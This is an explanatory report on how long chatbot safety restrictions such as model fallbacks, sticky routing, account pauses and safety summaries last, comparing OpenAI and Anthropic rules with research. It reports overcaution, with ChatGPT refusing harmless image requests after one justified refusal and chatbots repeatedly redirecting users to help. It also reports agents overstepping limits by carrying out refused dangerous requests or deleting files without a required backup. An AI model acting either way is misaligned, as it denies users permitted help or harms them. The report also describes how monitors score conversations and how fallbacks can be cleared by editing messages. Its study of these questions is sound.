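# How long safety restrictions triggered during a chatbot conversation should last

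## What is a runtime-triggered restriction, and why does its duration matter?

A runtime-triggered restriction is a temporary limit on a chatbot, or on someone's access to it, that software imposes during use after an automated check finds signs of risk. It may switch the conversation to a more cautious model, block some topics or pause the account. Most published work on these restrictions concerns what should trigger them, and far less examines how long they should last.

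An invented conversation shows the difficulty. A user named Dana tells a chatbot that she has not slept for three days and no longer sees the point of going on. An automated check flags the message as a sign of danger, and the service switches the conversation to a more cautious model, which asks whether she is safe and gives her a crisis line number. Dana replies that she is fine, just tired. Then she asks for help fixing a spreadsheet formula that should add up her team's overtime but returns an error.

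Should the cautious model answer Dana's question about the broken formula? If so, should it also answer her next question, and the one she asks on Thursday? The formula isn't dangerous, but Dana wrote something alarming four minutes ago, and people sometimes say "I'm fine" only because they are tired of being asked. The caution should end at some point, and somebody has to choose that point in advance because the software will apply the same choice to everyone who triggers the same check.

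### Monitor, trigger, restriction, release and scope

The automated check, called the monitor, scores messages, replies or whole conversations for risk. Engineers have built monitors in different ways. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a separate model that follows the conversation and sends the chatbot feedback at each turn, ranging from no intervention to an instruction to refuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, instead had Claude assess its own conversations by adding a short instruction after each reply.

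A trigger is a monitor result that switches a restriction on, and a release is the event that switches it off. The restriction in Dana's case is a fallback, meaning another model answers in place of the usual one. The substitute is often less capable, but not always. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers.

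A restriction's scope is what it covers, which may be one message, one conversation, one account or one kind of request. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described message-by-message switching in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, while Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported that OpenAI may pause whole accounts after several chats that dwell on violence. The wider the scope, the more a long restriction disrupts the user's other work. Dana could still get her overtime formula fixed during a month-long restriction on questions about medication, but a restriction on her whole account would get in her way within minutes.

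*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) applies a strict test of scope to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. When a user resumes an old task, a safety constraint the user set earlier applies again only if its scope and trigger both match the new request, and sharing a broad domain is not enough. Those constraints came from users rather than a monitor, but a similar test for a monitor's restrictions would probably still allow help with a broken overtime formula.

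### Learned caution and permanent bans

Dana would meet some of the same caution without a monitor, because companies train models to be careful. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for instance, describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fear, news and fiction about violence from a conversation that is moving toward threats. This trained caution has no timer or off switch, and depends on the text the model is given and how the company trained it.

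The two can look alike from the outside. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran something close to Dana's conversation 2,550 times across 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten suggestions of outside help, then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history. In 53.6% of the conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help again after the change of subject. The rate was 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 99.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The odds of another recommendation were about ten times higher when the user had disclosed an intent to act than when the user had expressed only a passive wish to be dead.

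That pattern resembles a restriction with a duration. But the researchers reached the models through a programming interface, with no system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot) and without the safety layers that a consumer app may add, so the pattern is best read as learned behaviour. A service could therefore lift Dana's restriction after a single message, and the ordinary model might still bring up the crisis line while she works on her spreadsheet. Learned persistence also varies between models. In all five model lines that Nepal and colleagues tested in two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help after fewer refusals. A timer that suits one model may therefore not suit its successor.

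A runtime restriction differs from a permanent ban in that the company expects to lift it, though sometimes only on vague terms. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, for example, mentions stricter filters for repeat violators that the company may remove "after a period of no or few violations".

### Tokens, turns and wall time

The duration of a restriction can be measured in wall time, turns or tokens. Wall time is ordinary time in minutes, hours and days. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. Tokens are the words or parts of words that language models process and generate.

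Ten turns may take two minutes if Dana sends short questions in quick succession, or two weeks if she returns to the same conversation every day or so. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations. After excluding the longest 1% of gaps, they found that ChatGPT users took an average of 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) to send their next message, while ChatGPT took 18.4 seconds to reply. At that pace, ten turns last nearly four and a half hours, though gaps vary so much that few real conversations match the average.

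Most of these conversations never reached ten turns at all. The mean was 4.62 and the median for ChatGPT was 2, with a few running into the hundreds. So a ten-turn restriction on a single conversation would usually mean "until the user leaves", whatever its designer had in mind. (People choose which chats to share, and chats about distress are presumably not the ones they pick, so the numbers for Dana's kind of conversation could be different.)

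Wall time has the opposite weakness, since it keeps running when nobody is typing. Ruf and Detyniecki (2025), in *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers*, analysed 40,065 conversations with a workplace chatbot and found a pause of half an hour or more in 5,073 of them, about one in eight, and a pause of over a day in 372. If Dana shut her laptop straight after the alarming message and came back forty minutes later, a thirty-minute restriction would have ended without any new evidence about how she was.

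Designers also can't rely on a model to notice that time has passed. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), Su, Wang and colleagues had models resume conversations at least thirty days after the date of a booked appointment. In 42 of the 92 replies where the model had looked up the current date, it still treated the appointment as upcoming. The error disappeared when the researchers told the models explicitly that the date had passed. They tested outdated appointments rather than outdated restrictions, but the same problem likely applies, so if a restriction is meant to depend on clock time, ordinary software should track the time and tell the model the result.

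Tokens are the least intuitive unit, but a designer can use a token count to work out when the alarming message drops out of the model's input. Ruf and Detyniecki explain that a basic chatbot sends the whole earlier conversation back to the model with every new message, and that some systems keep only a limited window of it. However, the count depends heavily on how much each side writes. In ShareChat the average user message had 135 tokens and the average reply 1,115, so the chatbot's own replies would use up most of a restriction measured in tokens. Ruf and Detyniecki also found conversations in which the first message alone reached the system's limit of 8,192 tokens, so a restriction of a few thousand tokens could expire immediately if Dana pasted in her whole spreadsheet.

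### Releasing too early and releasing too late

Whatever the clock, the release can come at the wrong moment in two directions, and different people pay for each.

Ending the restriction too early can harm the person at risk, or the people around that person when the danger is violence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that the same words can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, so a harmless-looking request is not enough to show that the danger has passed. Suppose Dana's spreadsheet lists her savings and insurance policies instead of her overtime, with a column for who should receive each one. A model working without the earlier part of the conversation would simply tidy the columns. Early release may also lead to flapping, in which the restriction switches on and off as the tone of her messages changes.

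If the restriction ends too late, it needlessly limits people who were never in danger, including Dana if she really was just tired. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) documents a case with much lower stakes. DeVilling opened 30 ChatGPT sessions by asking for the removal of a watermark from a copyrighted photograph, which ChatGPT refused to do. He then asked for unrelated pictures, such as a coffee cup on a wooden table. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests, compared with none of 40 in sessions without the watermark request, and he found no way to clear the block except to start a new conversation. DeVilling could observe only ChatGPT's behaviour, so it is unknown whether a deliberate restriction or something else caused the refusals, though this makes little difference to the user.

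When a user is distressed, too much caution can do more harm than leaving them without a picture. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that scripted disclaimers and sudden endings can feel like rejection and leave people in severe distress isolated, which may raise the risk that the refusal was meant to lower. Clinicians interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) said that a referral can come across as abandonment, but they still judged crisis support from a chatbot to be riskier. A restriction that lasts too long can therefore harm someone who really was at risk, as well as inconvenience people who weren't.

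### Why most flagged conversations are false alarms

How many people pay for a late release depends on how often the monitor is wrong, and when danger is rare it is wrong surprisingly often. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve a person at risk. The monitor catches 80% of those and also flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
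| At risk | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not at risk | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged conversations, 80 (about 14%) involve someone at risk. Many people would guess closer to 80% because they overlook how heavily safe conversations outnumber the others, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

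*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, gives the general rule. The likelihood ratio is the share of true cases that the monitor flags divided by the share of harmless cases that it flags, which here is 80% / 5% = 16. Multiplying the odds before the flag, 1 to 99, by this ratio gives the odds after the flag, 16 to 99, which is the same 14%. At a 1% base rate, the ratio would have to be 99 for a flag to be right even half the time.

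Real monitors can do better than the invented one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Its true-positive rate was thus 78 times its false-positive rate, and at a 1% base rate about 44% of its flags would be right. The comparison is a little generous because the tests measured agreement with another classifier and covered misuse rather than distress.

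Real base rates, though, can be far below 1%. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the invented monitor scored single messages at that base rate, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct. Current models fall short even when the base rate is much higher. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict malicious behaviour, assumed a base rate of 8% and set two targets: miss at most 25% of cases, and have at least 70% of flags correct. No model tested met both targets.

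The flag is still useful. It raises the chance that Dana is at risk from 1% to 14%, while the chance for a conversation without a flag is about 0.2%. A 14% chance of suicidal danger is ample reason to ask whether she is safe, but a weaker reason to restrict her for a week. With 495 false alarms to 80 true ones, a restriction that treats all flagged users alike holds about six people who do not need it for each one who might. Each extra minute is worthwhile only if it helps the person at risk more than six times as much as it harms someone who is not. This condition seems easy to meet just after the alarming message, but by Dana's third spreadsheet it is much less obvious that it is met. The original flag cannot settle the question because it contains no information about what has happened since.

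Release rules differ mainly in whether they use that later information. A fixed timeout ends the restriction after a set number of minutes or turns, whatever has happened in the meantime. A state-based exit ends it when the evidence meets a stated condition, such as a run of low scores from the monitor. Manual release keeps the restriction in place until a reviewer, or in some designs the user, resets it.

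## How long do current chatbots keep restrictions in force?

The restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly describe last from a single message to about five years for a thirteen-year-old. A few have an exact length, but the companies often promise only that a restriction is temporary. The rules also change as new models come out, so a rule from autumn 2025 may no longer apply.

### One message at a time

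OpenAI's shortest restriction is also the closest to Dana's case. In September 2025, after strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Turley said OpenAI was testing a safety router, which is software that picks which model answers. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router could switch it to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. In the statement, which Willison reproduced, Turley said that the switching was temporary and happened message by message, and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active.

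On that description, the restriction ends as soon as Dana sends a message that the router doesn't flag, which could be the one about her overtime formula. Turley did not specify whether the router scores only her latest message or the whole conversation. If it scores only the latest message, the ordinary model returns four minutes after she wrote that she no longer saw the point of going on. If it scores the whole conversation, the careful model could keep answering for as long as the chat lasts, because the alarming message is still there.

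A month later, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) described sending "sensitive parts of conversations" to reasoning models. It also described sending "these conversations" to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had chosen GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. The wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI rerouted only the sensitive parts or the whole conversation. By May 2026 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI may have changed the routing rule along with the models.

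### The rest of the conversation, or about an hour

Anthropic also switches models, but over hacking and biology rather than distress. Classifiers, which sort text into categories, check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If they flag a request about offensive hacking, biology that could be used for harm, or certain kinds of AI development, Claude's apps run it again on a less capable Opus model and show the user a notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation, though the user can switch back at any time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same rule for Opus 5 and 5.5. Both articles cite error rates as of September 2026, so the rule is fairly recent.

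This restriction is a latch, so it stays on until someone explicitly resets it. Unusually, the user who triggered it can reset it. On its own, the latch would do little to stop a determined attacker, but the classifiers keep checking every request after the user switches back. The latch probably does more to spare users repeated blocks than to stop attackers.

Switching back may not help much, either. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including the flagged request still in the conversation, so they may cause another fallback. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. The classifiers also read files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. In practice, the restriction can last as long as the flagged text stays in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation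 until they edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

Developers who build on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get much the same fallback, but for a different duration. They have to request fallbacks; otherwise, the API returns a refusal. If they do request them, a mechanism called sticky routing determines what happens next, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

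When the classifiers decline a request to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answers instead, the API stores a hash of the conversation up to that point, along with the name of the model that answered. A hash is a short string calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can practically recover the text from the hash. Each new request contains the earlier conversation, so the API can hash the opening part again, find the match and send the request straight to Opus 4.8. Anthropic keeps this record, which doesn't include the messages themselves, for about an hour.

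The subject of the new request makes no difference. If Dana's overtime question came after a flagged question about malware, it would go to Opus 4.8 as well. On the other hand, a developer who edited the flagged message would change the hash, and the API should then try Fable 5 again immediately. (Anthropic doesn't spell this out, but it follows from the way hashes work.)

Anthropic says it uses sticky routing to save developers money. Without it, a developer could pay on every turn for an attempt that the classifiers would predictably decline. The saving varies by subject, because Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output only when the request concerns biology, frontier AI development or extracting the model's hidden reasoning. An immediate refusal of a hacking request is free, so sticky routing mostly saves time and some of the developer's allowance of requests in those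 cases.

Cost explains why the API keeps a fallback in force at all, but not why it does so for an hour rather than ten minutes or a day. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether each new turn restarts the hour. At the average pace Yan and colleagues found among ChatGPT users, a person would send only about two more messages in that time, while a coding agent could send hundreds.

Anthropic also describes sticky routing as "best-effort" and warns developers that the API may try the original model again at any time. Returning to the original model early does little harm here because the classifiers check the request again. A restriction meant to protect someone could hardly work this way, since it would sometimes end for reasons unrelated to the danger.

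Some developers handle the fallback in their own software, using a component that Anthropic supplies. The conversation then stays on the fallback model for as long as their software reuses a saved record of the switch, with no stated time limit.

### Caution that carries over to later conversations

Dana could avoid most of these restrictions by opening a new chat, but OpenAI's safety summaries, announced on May 14, 2026, are meant for risks that span several conversations. When a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, a model trained for safety reasoning can write a short factual note about it. ChatGPT may use the note in a later conversation if a serious safety concern comes up. If Dana returned on Thursday to ask about the maximum dose of a medication, ChatGPT could take her earlier message into account, but the note should have no effect if she asked about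 overtime again.

OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" and does not specify how long. The company asked the mental health professionals who advised it how long the model should consider earlier context, but did not include their answer in the announcement.

OpenAI tested the updates on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these numbers are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

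In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more for deciding how long to keep a summary, because a mistaken one can affect later conversations until it expires.

OpenAI also added summaries to everyday chats and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This result comes closest to testing Dana's spreadsheet question, and it suggests that a note can stay on file without making ordinary help worse. OpenAI did not report how summaries affect replies to borderline questions, such as the one about medication, from people who are no longer in danger or never were. Those are the people who would be worse off if a summary lasted too long. OpenAI also did not report a comparison of summaries kept for different lengths of time.

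On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a similar approach to violence. If a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not define a warning sign. OpenAI also did not specify how far back "recent" goes.

### Ended chats and paused accounts

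Reuters reported that the October announcement also covered automatic chat endings, which apply to users of all ages. ChatGPT will be able to close a conversation if the user seems preoccupied with violence or the thought of badly hurting someone else. After several such endings, OpenAI may pause the account for a time. The company separately bans accounts that it finds have broken its rules on violent activity.

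An ended chat presumably stays closed, but the user can presumably start another, since otherwise OpenAI would hardly need a separate rule for people whose chats end repeatedly. So the pause is the real limit on access, but it has been described in the least detail. Neither Bot Mutiny nor *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported how many endings lead to a pause, how close together they must be or how long the pause lasts. The rollout was due to start within a few weeks of the announcement, so parts of it may already be in effect. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data from the second half of 2026, which may include some of these numbers.

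On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced interventions for people who try to find child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT. The user sees a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while specialist support remains available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually a closed account or a report to the authorities.

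OpenAI's 24-hour pause is a simple fixed timeout. A trial of deterrent messages, which two academics independently evaluated, helped OpenAI design the approach, but Newsroom America reported no test of the pause itself and no reason for choosing 24 hours rather than, say, 12 or 72.

### Account-wide limits on hacking and biology

OpenAI has used several versions of its rules for suspected hacking in 2026. In April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described the rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Classifiers sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. After repeated flags, Codex could send every request from the account to GPT-5.2 until the user cleared the flags through Trusted Access, a programme for approved security work, or the restriction lifted.

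By June, OpenAI was describing a different arrangement for some GPT-5.6 models, in which many recent risky requests about hacking or biology could trigger extra safety checks on everything the account sent. A security researcher might therefore wait longer even for an unrelated request, such as a recipe. Once GPT-5.6 was available in ChatGPT, activity in Codex could also slow down requests in ChatGPT. Users could retry on a faster, less capable model, but OpenAI would not switch them to it without telling them.

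OpenAI lifts these checks once the temporary period has ended and recent activity no longer meets its criteria for concern. New risky activity can extend the period, which is why OpenAI tells users that there is "no single duration". A user who thinks the checks are a mistake can send feedback, but that doesn't lift them immediately.

In its more recent help page on access for security work, which covers the GPT-6 models, OpenAI says users may still see a message about temporarily limited access or a fallback model. Some form of rerouting therefore seems to have continued with these models, but OpenAI doesn't say there how long it lasts.

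OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns API developers that the company may temporarily revoke access to certain models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. It mentions the length only in its advice on appeals, which is to contact support if they need access back before "the 7-day period" ends. OpenAI does not explain why it chose seven days.

If the developer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the person concerned for those seven days, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the whole organization, so one customer's experiments with malware could take a company's product offline for a week. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

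Anthropic makes its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies. It lifts these stricter filters after a period with few or no violations, but does not specify in its undated help article how long that period is or how many violations count as few.

This design could keep restrictions on users whose behaviour has improved. More sensitive filters will flag more harmless messages, and if Anthropic counts those flags as violations, these users could look as if they hadn't changed. Anthropic could avoid this by using the filters' ordinary sensitivity to decide when to lift the restriction, but it hasn't described how it counts violations.

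### Limits that last until the user proves their age

ChatGPT's limits for teenagers have no set duration, and a user can trigger them without writing anything dangerous. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced that the company would apply its under-18 rules whenever it was unsure of someone's age, and that adults could lift them by proving their age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) described a similar trigger, with the limits applying automatically if OpenAI's system estimates that a user is under 18 or if the user gives an age between 13 and 17.

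According to Constantin, the system keeps checking new signals, so it can move a user into the teen version after months of ordinary use. Adults placed there by mistake can confirm their age through Persona, a verification company. An adult who doesn't may stay restricted indefinitely, because OpenAI has described how new signals move people into the teen version but not whether they can move anyone out. The number of misplaced users therefore matters, but Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI gave no figure for it.

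The limits presumably last until age 18 for users who really are teenagers. OpenAI made them stricter in October 2026, when it announced that it would withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers even if they showed no sign of violent intent.

### Timed reminders and the law

Some rules are based on time but don't restrict the conversation. In July 2026 OpenAI made break reminders more frequent for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. Parents can also set quiet hours, when the chatbot is unavailable. This is one of the few cases where someone outside the company chooses the timing.

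Lawmakers have set intervals for reminders too. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at least every three hours of continuing use that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give users they know to be minors a similar reminder at the same interval and to suggest a break. Both laws also require operators to have a protocol for suicidal users. As enacted, neither law sets how long extra caution should last after someone like Dana triggers it.

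### The published rules compared

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and the makers of companion apps may well have comparable rules.

| Rule and date | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT router, autumn 2025 | Sensitive or emotional topics | One message | One message | Router chooses again |
| Claude apps' fallback, autumn 2026 | Flagged request about hacking, biology or AI development | One conversation | Rest of the conversation | User switches back |
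| Claude API's sticky routing, autumn 2026 | Earlier fallback in the same conversation | One conversation | About an hour, best-effort | Record expires |
| ChatGPT safety summaries, May 2026 | Signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others | Later conversations | "Limited time" | Summary expires |
| ChatGPT caution about violence, announced October 2026 | Warning signs in recent chats | Information open to misuse | No length given | No rule given |
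| ChatGPT chat endings, announced October 2026 | Signs of fixation on violence | One conversation | Presumably permanent | User starts a new chat |
| ChatGPT violence pause, announced October 2026 | Several ended chats | Account | "Temporary" | No rule given |
| ChatGPT child-safety pause, November 2026 | Attempt to find abusive material | Account | 24 hours, longer for repeats | Timer |
| OpenAI's extra checks, June 2026 | Many recent risky requests | Every request on the account | Varies | Timer plus acceptable recent activity |
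| OpenAI API's cyber limits, late 2026 | Suspicious activity above a threshold | One user or a whole organization | 7 days | Timer or support |
| Claude's enhanced filters, undated | Repeated violations | One user | No length given | Period with few or no violations |
| ChatGPT's under-18 limits, October 2026 | Estimated or stated age | Account | Open-ended | Proof of age |

The rules about misuse have exact durations, but the rules for suicide and violence don't. OpenAI publishes the 24-hour and seven-day periods but doesn't say how long a safety summary lasts. One might expect the reverse, because a company has a fair reason to hide a duration from people who would wait for it to pass, and someone looking for abusive images or writing malware seems more likely to do that than someone in Dana's state.

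Secrecy therefore probably explains only part of this. An account pause can't be programmed without some set length, and the affected user will notice when it ends. A safety summary can expire without anyone outside OpenAI knowing, so the company faces less pressure to give a figure or defend one. It may also still be deciding how long summaries should last in cases involving violence. In the October announcement, as Bot Mutiny quoted it, OpenAI said it was still working on how to "determine when and how to intervene".

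## Do restrictions last as long as their designers intend?

In tests, some restrictions lasted longer than intended and others ended too soon. ChatGPT kept refusing harmless requests after one justified refusal. Agents broke safety conditions that still applied, sometimes after only a few thousand tokens of small talk. Whether a restriction lasts as long as intended depends heavily on whether ordinary software enforces it, the model's instructions state it, or the model only infers it from the earlier conversation.

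### A refusal that outlasted its reason

DeVilling's watermark experiment is the clearest case of a restriction that lasted too long. He ran all 40 sessions by hand on November 14, 2025, in the ChatGPT web interface, which identified itself as GPT-5.1. In the 30 watermark sessions, he used a photograph from a property listing. After the first refusal, he asked for a clean recreation of the room, which ChatGPT also refused. (In early trials, ChatGPT had sometimes offered to make such a recreation and then refused to do it.) He then sent five requests in a fixed order: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern, a coffee cup and a Python function for mortgage payments. In the 10 control sessions, he sent only these five requests.

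ChatGPT refused 116 of 120 picture requests, and none in the controls. The refusals affected only images, since it wrote the Python function in every session. It refused all 30 requests for a picture of a coffee cup, though the cup was unrelated to property photographs.

Waiting didn't end the refusals. DeVilling found them about as common after five minutes as in the first two, and he followed the longest session for 9.3 minutes after the trigger. In 16 sessions, ChatGPT's cap on image generation interrupted him, and the refusals resumed once the cap cleared. Starting a new conversation ended them, and even after 30 watermark requests he saw no sign that ChatGPT had become stricter with his account.

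The timing data are less reliable than the totals. DeVilling's three time bins add up to 117 refusals rather than 116, and they cover all 120 requests even though he didn't systematically record times in the first 20 sessions. The refusals plausibly didn't decline over nine minutes, but the evidence is weak, and he didn't test what happens after an hour.

The main result is harder to dismiss, even though one person tested one interface on one day. The gap between 97% and 0% is too large for chance or a few misjudged replies to explain. The fixed order can't explain it either, because the controls used the same order. A temporary fault that day probably wasn't the cause, since a user had already described the same pattern on OpenAI's forum, in *DALL·E becomes overly sensitive after one blocked image*. But OpenAI has replaced its models several times since GPT-5.1, so ChatGPT may no longer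 behave this way.

### A hidden flag, or the refused request itself?

DeVilling suggests that ChatGPT may flag the whole session after a copyright violation and then block every later image. As evidence, he notes that the block did not weaken, text requests were unaffected, and the image cap did not reset anything. In 13 of the 30 sessions, ChatGPT's replies also gave the earlier requests as the reason for the block.

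DeVilling's second hypothesis is simpler. The refused request stays in the conversation, and whatever checks the image requests may read it again each time. This predicts nearly everything the flag predicts. Text in a conversation doesn't disappear as time passes, an image cap doesn't delete it, and a new chat doesn't include it. A check on images also shouldn't stop a Python function. ChatGPT's remarks fit both explanations, but they are weak evidence because they may be guesses based on the conversation.

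The four successful pictures favour the simpler explanation a little. They came from four different sessions, so each was a single success among three refusals. In one session ChatGPT drew the kitchen, which was first on the list, and then refused the bedroom, the pattern and the coffee cup. A plain flag would have had to lift for one picture and then come back. A check that rereads the conversation and scores it slightly differently each time could easily let one picture through. (So could a flag that only makes the filter more sensitive.)

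Anthropic's fallback is known to work similarly, since its classifiers reread a flagged request that is still in the conversation. An old refusal may also affect a model without any flag. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that an earlier, unrelated refusal made five of nine models significantly less likely to answer a later question and two more likely. Those effects were far smaller than DeVilling's, and Jordan didn't test whether an unrelated harmless exchange would have the same effect.

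So the context explanation seems more likely, but DeVilling's design can't confirm it. His controls contained neither an uploaded photograph nor a refusal, so the photograph alone might have caused the refusals. A better test would keep the conversation open and delete the refused exchange from what the model and its filters read. If the refusals stopped, that exchange was causing them. If they continued, ChatGPT was probably storing something elsewhere.

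How to fix a restriction that lasts too long depends on what causes it. A designer can put a timer on a flag, but a timer can't end an effect that comes from the text of the conversation, and nobody chose how long that effect would last.

### Prohibitions that fade in long conversations

Restrictions can also end too early. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, measured how often a model that had refused a dangerous request later carried it out under continued pressure. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

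Models can also stop following rules without any pressure. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 trials in which 12 models investigated a scripted software fault for up to 25 turns. At turn 2, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, three requiring something and five prohibiting something. After 5 to 25 turns, Gamage asked for a long report and checked it against the rules by text matching.

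The best-known result comes from Mistral Large 3. This table gives the percentage of its reports that followed each rule, with 30 trials at each depth:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with a status label | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
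| No headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist is too general. Compliance fell far for only two of the five prohibitions, and both concern things that models tend to use in long technical reports. The rules that fade may be the ones that go against a strong habit. Requirements can fail too, as when Qwen 3.5 included the audit tag in only 47% of its reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B followed almost every rule at every depth. Gamage gives rule-by-rule results for only four models.

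Gamage favors the explanation that the model gives less weight to the policy file as more text follows it. Another possibility is that following a requirement reinforces it, because each reply that includes the incident number is an example for the next. A reply without bullet points doesn't show that there is a rule against them, and once the model writes a bulleted list, that list becomes an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

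The amount of text predicted failure better than the number of turns did, so an instruction meant to hold for ten turns might weaken after three if the user pastes in long documents.

Nobody has shown that safety rules fade at the same rate as rules about bullet points. If they do, the failure could be hard to spot. Suppose the service tells the model to give Dana a crisis line number in every reply and not to discuss medication doses. The model might start answering questions about doses but keep including the number, and anyone who checked only for the number would think the restriction was still working.

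Gamage proposes repeating the prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but describes no test of this. The intervals are based on when half the reports broke the rule on bullet points, which would be far too late for a safety restriction.

### Conditions that agents overlook when a task resumes

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* is more relevant to safety because its rules protect files, money and email. In one of its 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to back up a data file before deleting it. A long, harmless conversation follows on unrelated topics such as Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus buildings. The user then asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file, with or without repeating the backup condition.

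The researchers also ran both versions with a short history. They counted a failure only when the agent completed the task safely with the condition repeated but unsafely without it, so the count excludes agents that couldn't do the task. GPT-5.5 failed in 11.5% of these matched pairs. The other six models' failure rates ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs that had a long history and did not repeat the condition, compared with 1.0% in each of the other three arrangements. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, so in the unsafe runs the condition was still in the text the model read but no longer affected what it did.

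Small failure rates also add up. If the agent has at least an ε chance of breaking the rule at each opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1% and 100 opportunities, that is about 63%. The formula doesn't apply if the chance keeps shrinking towards zero, for example because something reliably reminds the agent of the rule.

The proposed repair, STAR-Guard, has two layers. When a user states a safety condition, a language model stores it outside the conversation and restores it when a matching request arrives. Ordinary code then checks each action before it happens. If the agent tries to delete the file without a backup, the code makes the backup first or blocks the deletion.

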